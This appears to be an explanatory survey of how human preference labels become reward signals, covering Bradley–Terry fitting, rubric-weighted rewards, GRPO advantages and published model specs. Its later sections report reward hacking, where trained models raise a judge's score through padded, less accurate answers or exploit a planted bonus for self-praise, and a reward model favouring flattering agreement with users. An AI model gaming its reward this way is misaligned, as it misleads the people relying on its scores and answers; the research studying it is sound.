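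Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled all the posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
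| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group is the most relevant to preference data. Its members had an objective-sounding question and a definition to apply, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions. A developer who tells labellers to choose "the more helpful reply" and defines "helpful" in one sentence will probably get personal opinions too, though the labels will look as if they follow a standard. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because such labels neither properly capture people's beliefs nor consistently reflect one belief. Some of InstructGPT's labels may fall in this middle ground, since its labellers followed complex instructions but also had to rely on intuition.

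Both kinds of guideline have drawbacks. A prescriptive guideline lets outsiders see which belief the labels encode, so they can challenge it, but somebody has to choose that belief and write it down in enough detail. Facebook's guidelines for moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even rules of that length leave gaps that labellers fill with their own judgement. Descriptive guidelines make it hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake. Capturing a representative spread of opinion also takes dozens or hundreds of labellers per item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 labellers but only 15 texts.

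A policy writer with interview findings can put participants' reasons into a prescriptive guideline, where they will help labellers decide cases the rule doesn't mention. The reasons then influence the label, but the reward model still receives only the labeller's choice.

### How 60 choices out of 100 become a reward

Most reward models learn from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, give the standard version. Each reply has a reward *r*, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

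P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1.10 gives 0.75, and a difference of 2.20 gives 0.90. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 people compare replies A and B, and 60 choose A. The probability of choosing A that best fits their choices is 0.6, so A's reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Only this difference affects the fit, so rewards of 0.41 and 0 fit as well as rewards of 5.41 and 5.

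Two very different groups could have made those choices. In the first, everyone finds the replies nearly equal and leans slightly towards A. In the second, one community always wants A and the other always wants B.

| | Community 1 (60 people) | Community 2 (40 people) | Total choosing A | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to A | 36 choose A | 24 choose A | 60 | 0.41 |
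| The communities disagree outright | 60 choose A | 0 choose A | 60 | 0.41 |

In the first case, where everyone leans slightly to A, a chatbot that learns to give reply A slightly disappoints some people. In the second, where the communities are divided, it gives 40 people a reply they would always reject. The developer could tell the cases apart by asking everyone to choose again a month later. People who lean slightly to A would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas people in the divided communities would always repeat it. She could also compare the communities' choices if she had recorded who belonged to which.

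A single scale can hide even more when there are three replies. Suppose a third of patients rank the replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of patients then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward, just as it would if patients had no preference among them.

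### Where a reward model contradicts its labels

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how often a reward model's scores contradict the human choices it was trained on. They used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 response pairs, labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. In 26% of the pairs, or about 41,800, the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the labeller rejected, which they call "alignment resistance".

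In their abstract, Revel and colleagues attribute the 26% to portions of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the human labels, but in their results section and table they calculate it over the whole dataset. The figure combines two groups of pairs. On 18% of pairs, the labeller was contradicted by both an earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on this dataset, and the later version. On the other 8%, the earlier version agreed with the labeller and the later one didn't. Training raised overall agreement from 57% to 74%.

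The 26% resistance can reflect disagreement between people as well as a failure to learn. A reward model that has learned the 60–40 split perfectly still contradicts 40 of the 100 labels, because it can rank only one reply higher. If people split 74 to 26 on every pair, even a perfect reward model would show 26% resistance. The dataset records only one choice per pair, so it can't show how much of the resistance comes from disagreement.

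There are signs that many of the choices were close. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 other features, such as eloquence. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it found no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. (These percentages must leave out the pairs it couldn't separate, since it had a preference in only about a quarter of the dataset.)

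Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models apply a shared standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labellers'. The labellers may have made mistakes or cared about something else. The woman who chose reply A thought B was more honest, and a model that checked only for helpful and harmless content might find no reason for her to reject B.

The reward model was also sensitive to tone. When the researchers had another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, agreement with the labellers fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The reward model is small by current standards, at 435 million parameters, and a larger one might fit the choices better, but it would still have to give one score to a reply on which people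 disagree.

### Recording who chose and why

Developers can keep some of this information by storing each person's label separately instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose 54 of the 60 people in community 1 (90%) and 6 of the 40 in community 2 (15%) choose reply A, so the total is again 60. A single reward model would learn a difference of 0.41 in favour of A. Separate models would learn a difference of 2.20 in favour of A for the first community and 1.73 in favour of B for the second.

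Models that learn each annotator's labels separately can also be better than standard models at predicting a single combined label, as in work on detecting abusive language that Röttger and colleagues describe. In another approach, called jury learning, a model predicts how a chosen group of annotators would judge a text, though as with the other labels, these judgements don't include reasons. The developer has to decide who should be in the group, a choice that goes undiscussed when labels are combined by majority vote.

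Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, collected reasons by having people talk to a language model before they labelled anything. Their system, IRDA, builds a separate reward model for each person:

1. The system shows a varied set of examples of an agent's behaviour. The person says whether each one fits a value, such as respect, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others. The person explains which of them matter, and can go back and change earlier answers.
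3. The system picks the example it is least sure about and asks for another judgement with a reason.
4. The whole conversation becomes part of a prompt, and the language model uses it to judge new cases as that person would.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards the other agents. IRDA matched their later labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version with examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. Respectful and disrespectful cases counted equally, so guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, and the scores were 65% and 53%. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

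The grid study also shows that pooling labels can reduce accuracy when people mean different things by the same word. Participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only two of them used the same set. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person averaged 59% accuracy. A network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing, although it had 21 times as much data.

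Participants agreed more about the car, and plain labels did better there. Neural networks trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79%, and a pooled network reached 77%. Labelling was also quicker. Participants spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue but labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12, so 30 labels would have taken around 7 minutes. The dialogue is therefore most useful when people's ideas of a value differ and each person can judge only a few examples.

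The dialogue can also change what people think. Some participants revised their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues consider this a benefit, because people often work out their preferences as they go. But participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so part of IRDA's advantage may come from predicting judgements that its own suggestions had influenced. The participants all came from one university, the system used GPT-3.5, and neither study involved chatbot replies.

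Written feedback can help a reward model even when there is no disagreement to preserve. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, considered an expert who can judge a model's work well but has time to grade only a little of it. A "proxy" reward model grades the rest. During training, the proxy's scores eventually rise while the expert's scores fall, which researchers call over-optimization. To address this, they periodically collected new written feedback from the expert and used it to update the proxy.

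They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. They measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

| How the feedback reached the proxy | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric based on the feedback, placed in the proxy's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
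| Further training on the expert's written assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the research plans, the rubric did no better than the proxy's original prompt, which achieved 39%. Further training worked much better. In the short-story task, the expert's comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned only to predict the scores over-optimized within 200 training steps after every update. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy the comments without the scores, it did as well as a proxy given both.

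Claude Opus models stood in for human experts in these experiments and wrote detailed reasoning about every story before scoring it. A tired human specialist might write only "flat ending", which would explain her score less fully. Each experiment also had only one expert, so the results don't show what a proxy would learn from two who disagreed. The proxy still turned what it had learned into a number for each story or plan.

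### Inferring criteria from the choices

Developers often have many recorded choices but no reasons for them. Several methods try to infer a rubric that would have produced those choices.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's ARGO, which starts from an existing reward model. A language model writes rubrics, and a judge model uses each one to compare pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write rubrics that make the judge's choices match the reward model's.

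Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The users' rubric favoured confident replies that accepted the user's premise and supplied something concrete ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"). The experts' rubric favoured accuracy, short refusals and answers without extra options. The two groups had also seen different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the contrast.

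A rubric that describes a reward model is useful for finding the model's faults. A developer who reads that her reward model favours agreement with the user's premise can look for flattery before she trains a chatbot on it. But the reward model is itself only a model of people's choices. Rubrics learned from the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics learned from the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. It may also smooth out real disagreement, since a 60–40 split between two communities becomes a mild preference for one response.

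Xie and colleagues derived criteria directly from preference labels and needed only 70 pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that might explain the choice. A judge model then applies them, and if its choice doesn't match the label, the language model revises the criteria and tries again. The system keeps a varied set of successful criteria with little overlap, and stops when new pairs add little. It ended with about 60 criteria under five headings.

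With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench2, a test of how well judges pick the better response, rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences.

Their results support a narrower claim, because Qwen3-8B already chose correctly about three times in four without a rubric. The 70 pairs therefore refined a judgement it had learned from far more data. A grading prompt that other researchers wrote by hand raised its accuracy to 78.9%. The study's four tests, including RewardBench2, also cover areas such as reasoning and coding, where people are more likely to agree than about how to break bad news.

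The source of the labels made little difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% across the four tests with rubrics from human choices and 84.4% with rubrics from GPT-4's judgements. The method evidently finds criteria for generally good answers, which is also a reason to doubt that it recovers what particular people were thinking.

The check on each criterion can't establish the reason for a choice either, because it tests only whether the criterion leads to the recorded choice. The woman chose reply A because she wasn't ready for the figures. But A also ended with a question, so "prefer the reply that ends with a question" would pass the check, as would "prefer the shorter reply" if A was shorter. More pairs can rule out some of these explanations, especially a pair in which the long reply asks first and the short one gives the figures. Asking the woman would be quicker, and a developer can store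 her answer with the label.

A criterion can predict every choice people make and still leave out their reasons. Two patients wanted a day before hearing survival figures. One was waiting for her husband, and the other expected to stop listening after the first shock. "Offers a delay" would predict both choices, but if the chatbot gave all the figures at once the next day, that might suit the first patient but not the second.

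## Adding rubric scores into a reward, and what training does with the sum

A rubric could give each of those patients' reasons its own criterion, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each reply, so the developer still has to combine the criteria. The usual way is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a judge model mark each criterion as met or not met, and then calculate:

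reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a policy writer drafts a rubric for the scholarship dialogue, in which a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that they no longer counted as underprivileged. Two new replies each fail one criterion. The first explains the rules, cites the scholarship office and says how to apply, but adds that engineers shouldn't be asking for charity. The second is polite, correct and sourced, but doesn't tell the user what to do next.

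| Criterion | Weight | Reply that demeans the user | Reply with no next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a source | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not judge the user's standing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Offers a next step | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **9** |

Both replies score 9/12, or 0.75, because the rubric gives an insult and a missing next step the same weight. The developer could instead make the third criterion a condition, so that any reply that fails it scores 0 overall. The first reply would then score 0, and the second would still score 0.75.

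### From scores to changes in the model

Most of the training experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' study). GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

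Here is a group of four, made up of the two replies above, a perfect one, and one that is respectful and offers a next step but is wrong and has no source:

| Reply | Weighted sum | Advantage | Sum with the condition | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| Demeans the user | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −1.52 |
| Has no next step | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.51 |
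| Inaccurate and unsourced | 0.50 | −1.41 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

Training on this group does not push the model away from the insult when the reward is a plain sum, but with the condition, the push away from the insult is the strongest in the group. As a side effect, the inaccurate reply is now only slightly below average, so training does little to discourage it.

A criterion's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how the other replies score on it. If all the replies in a group are accurate, accuracy adds 4 points to each and has no effect on the advantages.

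### Vetoes, ordered priorities and separate scores

A condition like this acts as a veto, which gives the judge's mistakes a larger effect on the score. If the judge wrongly decides that a perfect reply is condescending, the reply loses all 12 points instead of 3. A veto can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, because if every reply in a group demeans the user, they all score zero, including the accurate ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defends partial credit on similar grounds, since partial credit can separate replies that would all fail a strict test, but warns that it can also reward incomplete replies.

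Training maximises the average reward, so a veto does not work as an absolute ban either. Suppose one style of reply meets every criterion nine times out of ten and demeans the user the tenth time, when the veto cuts its reward to 0. Its average reward is 0.90. A second style never demeans anyone but never gives a source, so it always scores 10/12, or 0.83. Training favours the first style, and would do so until it demeaned more than one user in six.

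Ordered priorities have the same weakness. A developer who puts respect first, then accuracy, a next step and a source, can use weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so a respectful reply always beats a demeaning one. This is true even if the respectful reply is false, cites no source and offers no next step (8/15 against 7/15), which the developer may not want. The order also holds only between individual replies, not on average. A 10% risk of losing the 8 points for respect lowers the average score by 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point a source adds.

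To limit how often something happens, she can keep its score separate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which balances separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness using constrained optimization. For the scholarship chatbot, this could mean raising the other three scores as far as possible while keeping demeaning replies below one in a thousand. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but a focus group could discuss "one in a thousand" more easily than a weight of 3.

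### A judge that reads the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge combine the criteria itself. The judge reads the prompt, the reply and the full rubric, with each criterion labelled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. This judge could give the demeaning reply a 3 and the other an 8 even if nobody had written a veto. But a developer who disagreed with the 3 couldn't check it against a sum of scores for each criterion.

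In the first version of their paper, they compared four rewards on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 prompts from the HealthBench medical test:

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 0.2489 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.2979 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 0.3155 |
| Judge's rating with the whole rubric | 0.3194 |

The gain from 0.2489 to 0.3194 is large, but a judge with a reference answer and no rubric did almost as well (third row). A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so much of the benefit may have come from the content of those answers.

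A later experiment in the paper helps separate the two. Models trained with neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. A rubric written without a reference raised this to 32.0%, a reference without a rubric to 31.7%, and a rubric written from a reference to 35.9%. Models trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. The rubric format therefore seems to help on its own. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models, so some of the gain may reflect learning what that judge scores highly.

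### Checklists and the choice of weights

A checklist reward works much the same way but takes its criteria from the user's instruction. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model reads several replies of varying quality to an instruction and lists the ways they could fail. It turns each failure into a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. A judge scores a reply on each question 25 times and averages the results. A short program helps where code can check the answer, such as whether a text contains three commas. The researchers used the weighted averages to decide which of two replies to prefer, and trained a model on those preferences for 130,000 instructions.

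Training with checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five of the paper's tests, while training with ordinary reward models made it better on some and worse on others. One of those reward models produced much better results than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the paper's title is slightly overstated.

The researchers define an acceptable reply as one that gets a "yes" to every question, but their reward is an average. A user who asks for a vegetarian recipe in under 200 words could receive a short, clear recipe with chicken in it, and it would still get credit for being short and clear. The average is useful for comparing two imperfect replies, but a high average doesn't mean the reply is acceptable.

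A language model chose the weights for the checklists. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label the criteria, then set the weights themselves at 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". When they removed the labels, the trained model's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, so their choice of numbers may not have mattered much for the average medical question.

Weights may still matter to a particular user. Equal weights wouldn't help the scholarship applicant either, since both replies would score 3/4. The focus-group participants whose remarks led to the rule about assumptions never assigned weights. A developer could show such participants the two replies and ask which is worse, without asking them to put a number on respect. If nearly all of them pick the insult, the weights are wrong or the rubric needs a veto.

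### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Training increases the reward a model gets. It does nothing to preserve a quality that isn't rewarded, and will remove that quality if doing so increases the reward. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model raises its score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for two causes of reward hacking: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

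The judge's error rate is the share, by weight, of the criteria it newly marked as met that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the new credit the model gained in each period was undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The examples below are invented for the scholarship chatbot:

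- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for an office and a deadline, and the reply names only the office.
- **Reading in something the reply doesn't state (34.6%).** The reply gives an income limit, and the judge assumes it is for the right year.
- **Accepting something nearby (29.4%).** The reply discusses student loans, and the judge credits it with discussing scholarships.

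A policy writer can make the first mistake less likely by splitting the criterion in two. Changing the wording may help less with the others.

To test whether an accurate judge would solve the problem, Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original version on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale without the rubric, the trained version scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

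The contents of the rubrics suggest an explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the reply left out something unwanted. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or irrelevant. The scholarship rubric has no criterion for relevance or length, so it wouldn't penalize a model for offering ten next steps to a user who needed one.

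This evidence shows that answer length, false claims and scores for included content rose together, but not that one caused the others. The researchers ran each training configuration once, and models made all the comparisons. The model trained with the better judge kept improving on HealthBench until training ended, although about 76% of the weight in that test's physician rubrics also rewards included content. Asking physicians to compare the answers without a rubric would help settle whether the answers had become worse.

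Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with different models in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score dropped by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness could explain the gap between the two scores, but not why one fell as the other rose. A developer who watched only the training judge would have kept the later, worse model.

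In these experiments, researchers have to infer what the model was exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted a known fault by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, a blessing or particular words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally learned this sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The bonus was large and deliberate, so the experiment shows how much damage a biased judge can do, but not how often real judges are this biased.

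### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues think that models can exploit a rubric partly because it never changes. If "well organised" earns points on every prompt, a model that learns to open each answer with a neat bulleted summary is rewarded every time. Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Every reply to a prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable.

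Late in training, the average score Claude gave on the medical questions was 30.1% with half the criteria dropped and 28.2% without dropout. On the science questions, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. The peak scores barely differed. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since the science score fell by 16 points with dropout and 22 without. A developer who uses a veto would need to exempt it from dropout, or on some steps the model could insult users without penalty.

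Rezaei and colleagues add criteria instead. A rubric about testing for carbon dioxide might award 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. A reply that says this and then wanders into an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same 9 points, and nobody thought to forbid the digression in advance. Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences as they appear:

1. For each prompt, the current model writes eight replies, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
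2. A language model compares them in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the replies on the old and new criteria together, and the training step goes ahead.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed, human-written rubrics gave it a 46.4% win rate on AlpacaEval. Adding criteria during training raised this to 55.0% when the comparison was with the model from the previous step, and to 54.0% when it was with the original model. (The text of the paper credits the 55.0% to the original-model version, but its table doesn't.)

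Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, so AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for length. On that measure, the model scored 28.2% before this training, 28.0% with the human-written rubrics, and 30.4% and 31.5% with the two versions of OnlineRubrics. Most of the improvement in the unadjusted win rate disappears after the adjustment, and the human-written rubrics show no gain. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics reward models for saying more.

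The new criteria also come from a language model, which determines both what counts as an improvement and how much weight it gets. Some of its criteria were sensible guards against gaming, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". But if the scholarship chatbot began to promise users that they would get the money, the model comparing replies might treat the promise as welcome encouragement, even though participants would see it as false hope. A developer could save the new criteria and show a sample to the people whose remarks produced the original rubric. She could also look for faults before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does.

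### Keeping the judge to the rubric's intent

The rubric can stay the same while the judge's reading of it changes. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call this "rubric execution drift". A judge model may interpret a criterion differently if someone rewords the prompt, puts the criteria in another order or switches to another model. Their system, RULERS, tries to prevent this in three stages:

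1. **Locking.** A language model converts the rubric once into a checklist with anchors and rules about evidence. The system stores this version and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. **Evidence.** The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites parts of the text in support. Where possible, a program checks that the citations follow the rules.
3. **Calibration.** The system uses 200 texts that people have scored to adjust the judge's scores to the human scale, in case the judge is generally harsher or more lenient.

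Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows two of their four tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Student essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the rubric and gives a score | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| The same, with calibration | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 |

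On the essays, calibration accounts for only about a third of the improvement, so the locked checklist and the citations seem to matter too. On the summaries, it accounts for about half, and another checklist method with calibration reached 0.39, too close to RULERS's score to say which is better. RULERS was also not the best method on the summaries when Llama models judged them. Its agreement with people stayed fairly steady when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric, which is the most direct evidence that it reduces drift.

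Nobody trained a model on the scores from these tests. *CM2* (2026) does use a related method to train models that operate software tools, with yes-or-no items tied to explicit evidence. It is unclear how well a locked rubric would hold up in training on open-ended replies. Yang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to a fixed target, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a standardised evaluator may be easier to game. A developer might be able to combine a locked rubric with a changing target by fixing what each criterion means and varying which criteria count at each step.

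Citations help more with some criteria than others. A judge can quote an insult or the sentence that offers a next step. But when it decides that a reply does not judge the user's standing, it has nothing to quote, so a checker would have to read the whole reply to find out whether the judge missed something.

Locking also preserves any flaws in the rubric, as Hong and colleagues point out. If the criterion about standing doesn't explain what judging someone's standing looks like, the locked version might cover open insults but not the original chatbot's remark that an engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged", and the judge would then pass that remark every time.

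## Keeping examples and reasons beside the rule

A judge that keeps passing the remark about an engineer being "no longer considered underprivileged" might stop if the criterion came with the case that prompted it. An annotated exemplar records such a case with a judgement on it and the reasons for that judgement. The exemplar below uses the scholarship dialogue from Bergman and colleagues' focus groups.

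| Part | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD, then mentions a degree in the subject and five years as a software engineer | Study, shortened |
| Response | The chatbot says the user isn't eligible, because someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged" | Study |
| Judgement | Unacceptable | Constructed from participants' comments |
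| Reasons | The chatbot should admit that it can't "make a determination from [its] vantage point". "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat" | Participants' words |
| Who judged | Members of the Southeast Asian focus groups | Study |
| Near-miss | The user has pasted in the official rules, which exclude anyone with more than three years of paid work. The chatbot says that under these rules the user isn't eligible. Acceptable | Constructed |

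The near-miss shows how far the judgement extends. In both cases the chatbot gives the user bad news because of those five years, but in the second it has the rules available. A grader who saw only the first case might conclude that a chatbot should never tell anyone they are ineligible. But nobody in the study judged the second case, so a developer would have to ask participants whether they agree.

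Recording who judged the reply also matters. These participants could say how the reply would affect an applicant, but a financial-aid officer would know more about who qualifies. If the officer later disagrees with the participants about eligibility, the developer can correct that part and keep their comments about discouragement.

### Where an exemplar can go

The original reply can serve as a rubric's "not met" anchor for the criterion about judging the user's standing. The whole exemplar can appear under the rule in a specification as a worked example, where a policy writer, a critic and a model can read it.

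A developer can put the rule, with its examples and reasons, in the prompt a judge model gets each time it scores a reply. This doesn't change the judge's parameters, and the developer can replace a bad example and rerun the scores the same day. But each example makes the prompt longer and every judgement more expensive.

The last place is the training data. She might write a better reply and train the chatbot to produce it, or store the two replies as a preference pair. The pair doesn't contain the participants' reasons, so to include them she would also have to train on text that does. A mistaken example is harder to undo here, because deleting it from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it.

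### Examples in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published examples with its rules from the start. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes a note with its rule about complying with the law, which says that legality can depend on where the developer and user are. The October 2025 *Model Spec* puts commentary in separate blocks so that readers can distinguish it from instructions to the model. It also uses short examples to explain its terms. A "guideline", for instance, is an instruction that context can implicitly override. When a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request lifts the guideline against swearing.

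According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most of the spec's longer examples pair a compliant response with a violation, often for a hard prompt near the boundary between them. In one, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the other begins with ethical questions. OpenAI labels the second a violation because it emphasises the need to justify the tobacco company ethically. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and also uses them to demonstrate tone, which is hard to describe in prose.

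A pair like this compares two responses to the same situation, while a near-miss changes the situation. In a near-miss where the user asked whether starting a tobacco company would be wrong, the ethical questions would be a reasonable reply. A grader can learn from the pair which response is better here, but also needs a near-miss to learn when that judgment no longer applies.

OpenAI tries to leave out details that would make an example ambiguous or complicated. This keeps the main conflict clear, but it can also remove the details that made people react as they did. An editor who wanted a simple illustration of "don't guess" might cut the scholarship applicant's rural background and work history, and the reply would then look like an ordinary factual error.

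OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new arrangement is meant to explain why the model should act as it does. In one example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. The merged STELA rule forbade assumptions about a user "unless explicitly stated", which leaves a grader unsure whether an earlier remark still counts. The job-offer example shows that it can, and adds a safeguard in case the person's priorities have changed.

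In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples are too easy because every consideration points to the same answer, so a model doesn't learn what to do when considerations conflict. He made much the same complaint about an earlier version of the spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The scholarship exemplar has this weakness because the chatbot's reply is unsupported, condescending and discouraging, and would fail on any one of those grounds. A harder case would be a polite reply that says the user probably won't qualify, gives a good reason, and suggests checking with the scholarship office. Some participants might welcome the honesty, and others might still find it discouraging. A developer can look for cases like this by showing people the situation without the verdict. If everyone gives the same answer before reading the rule, the example may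 still demonstrate tone, but it won't help much with disputed cases.

### Explaining the reasons to the model

Anthropic relies more on explanation in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wrote the document mainly for Claude, while OpenAI describes people as the Model Spec's primary audience. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose. It worries that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than its writer intended. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to act as though protecting itself mattered more than helping. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's October revision, if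 anything, widened the difference.

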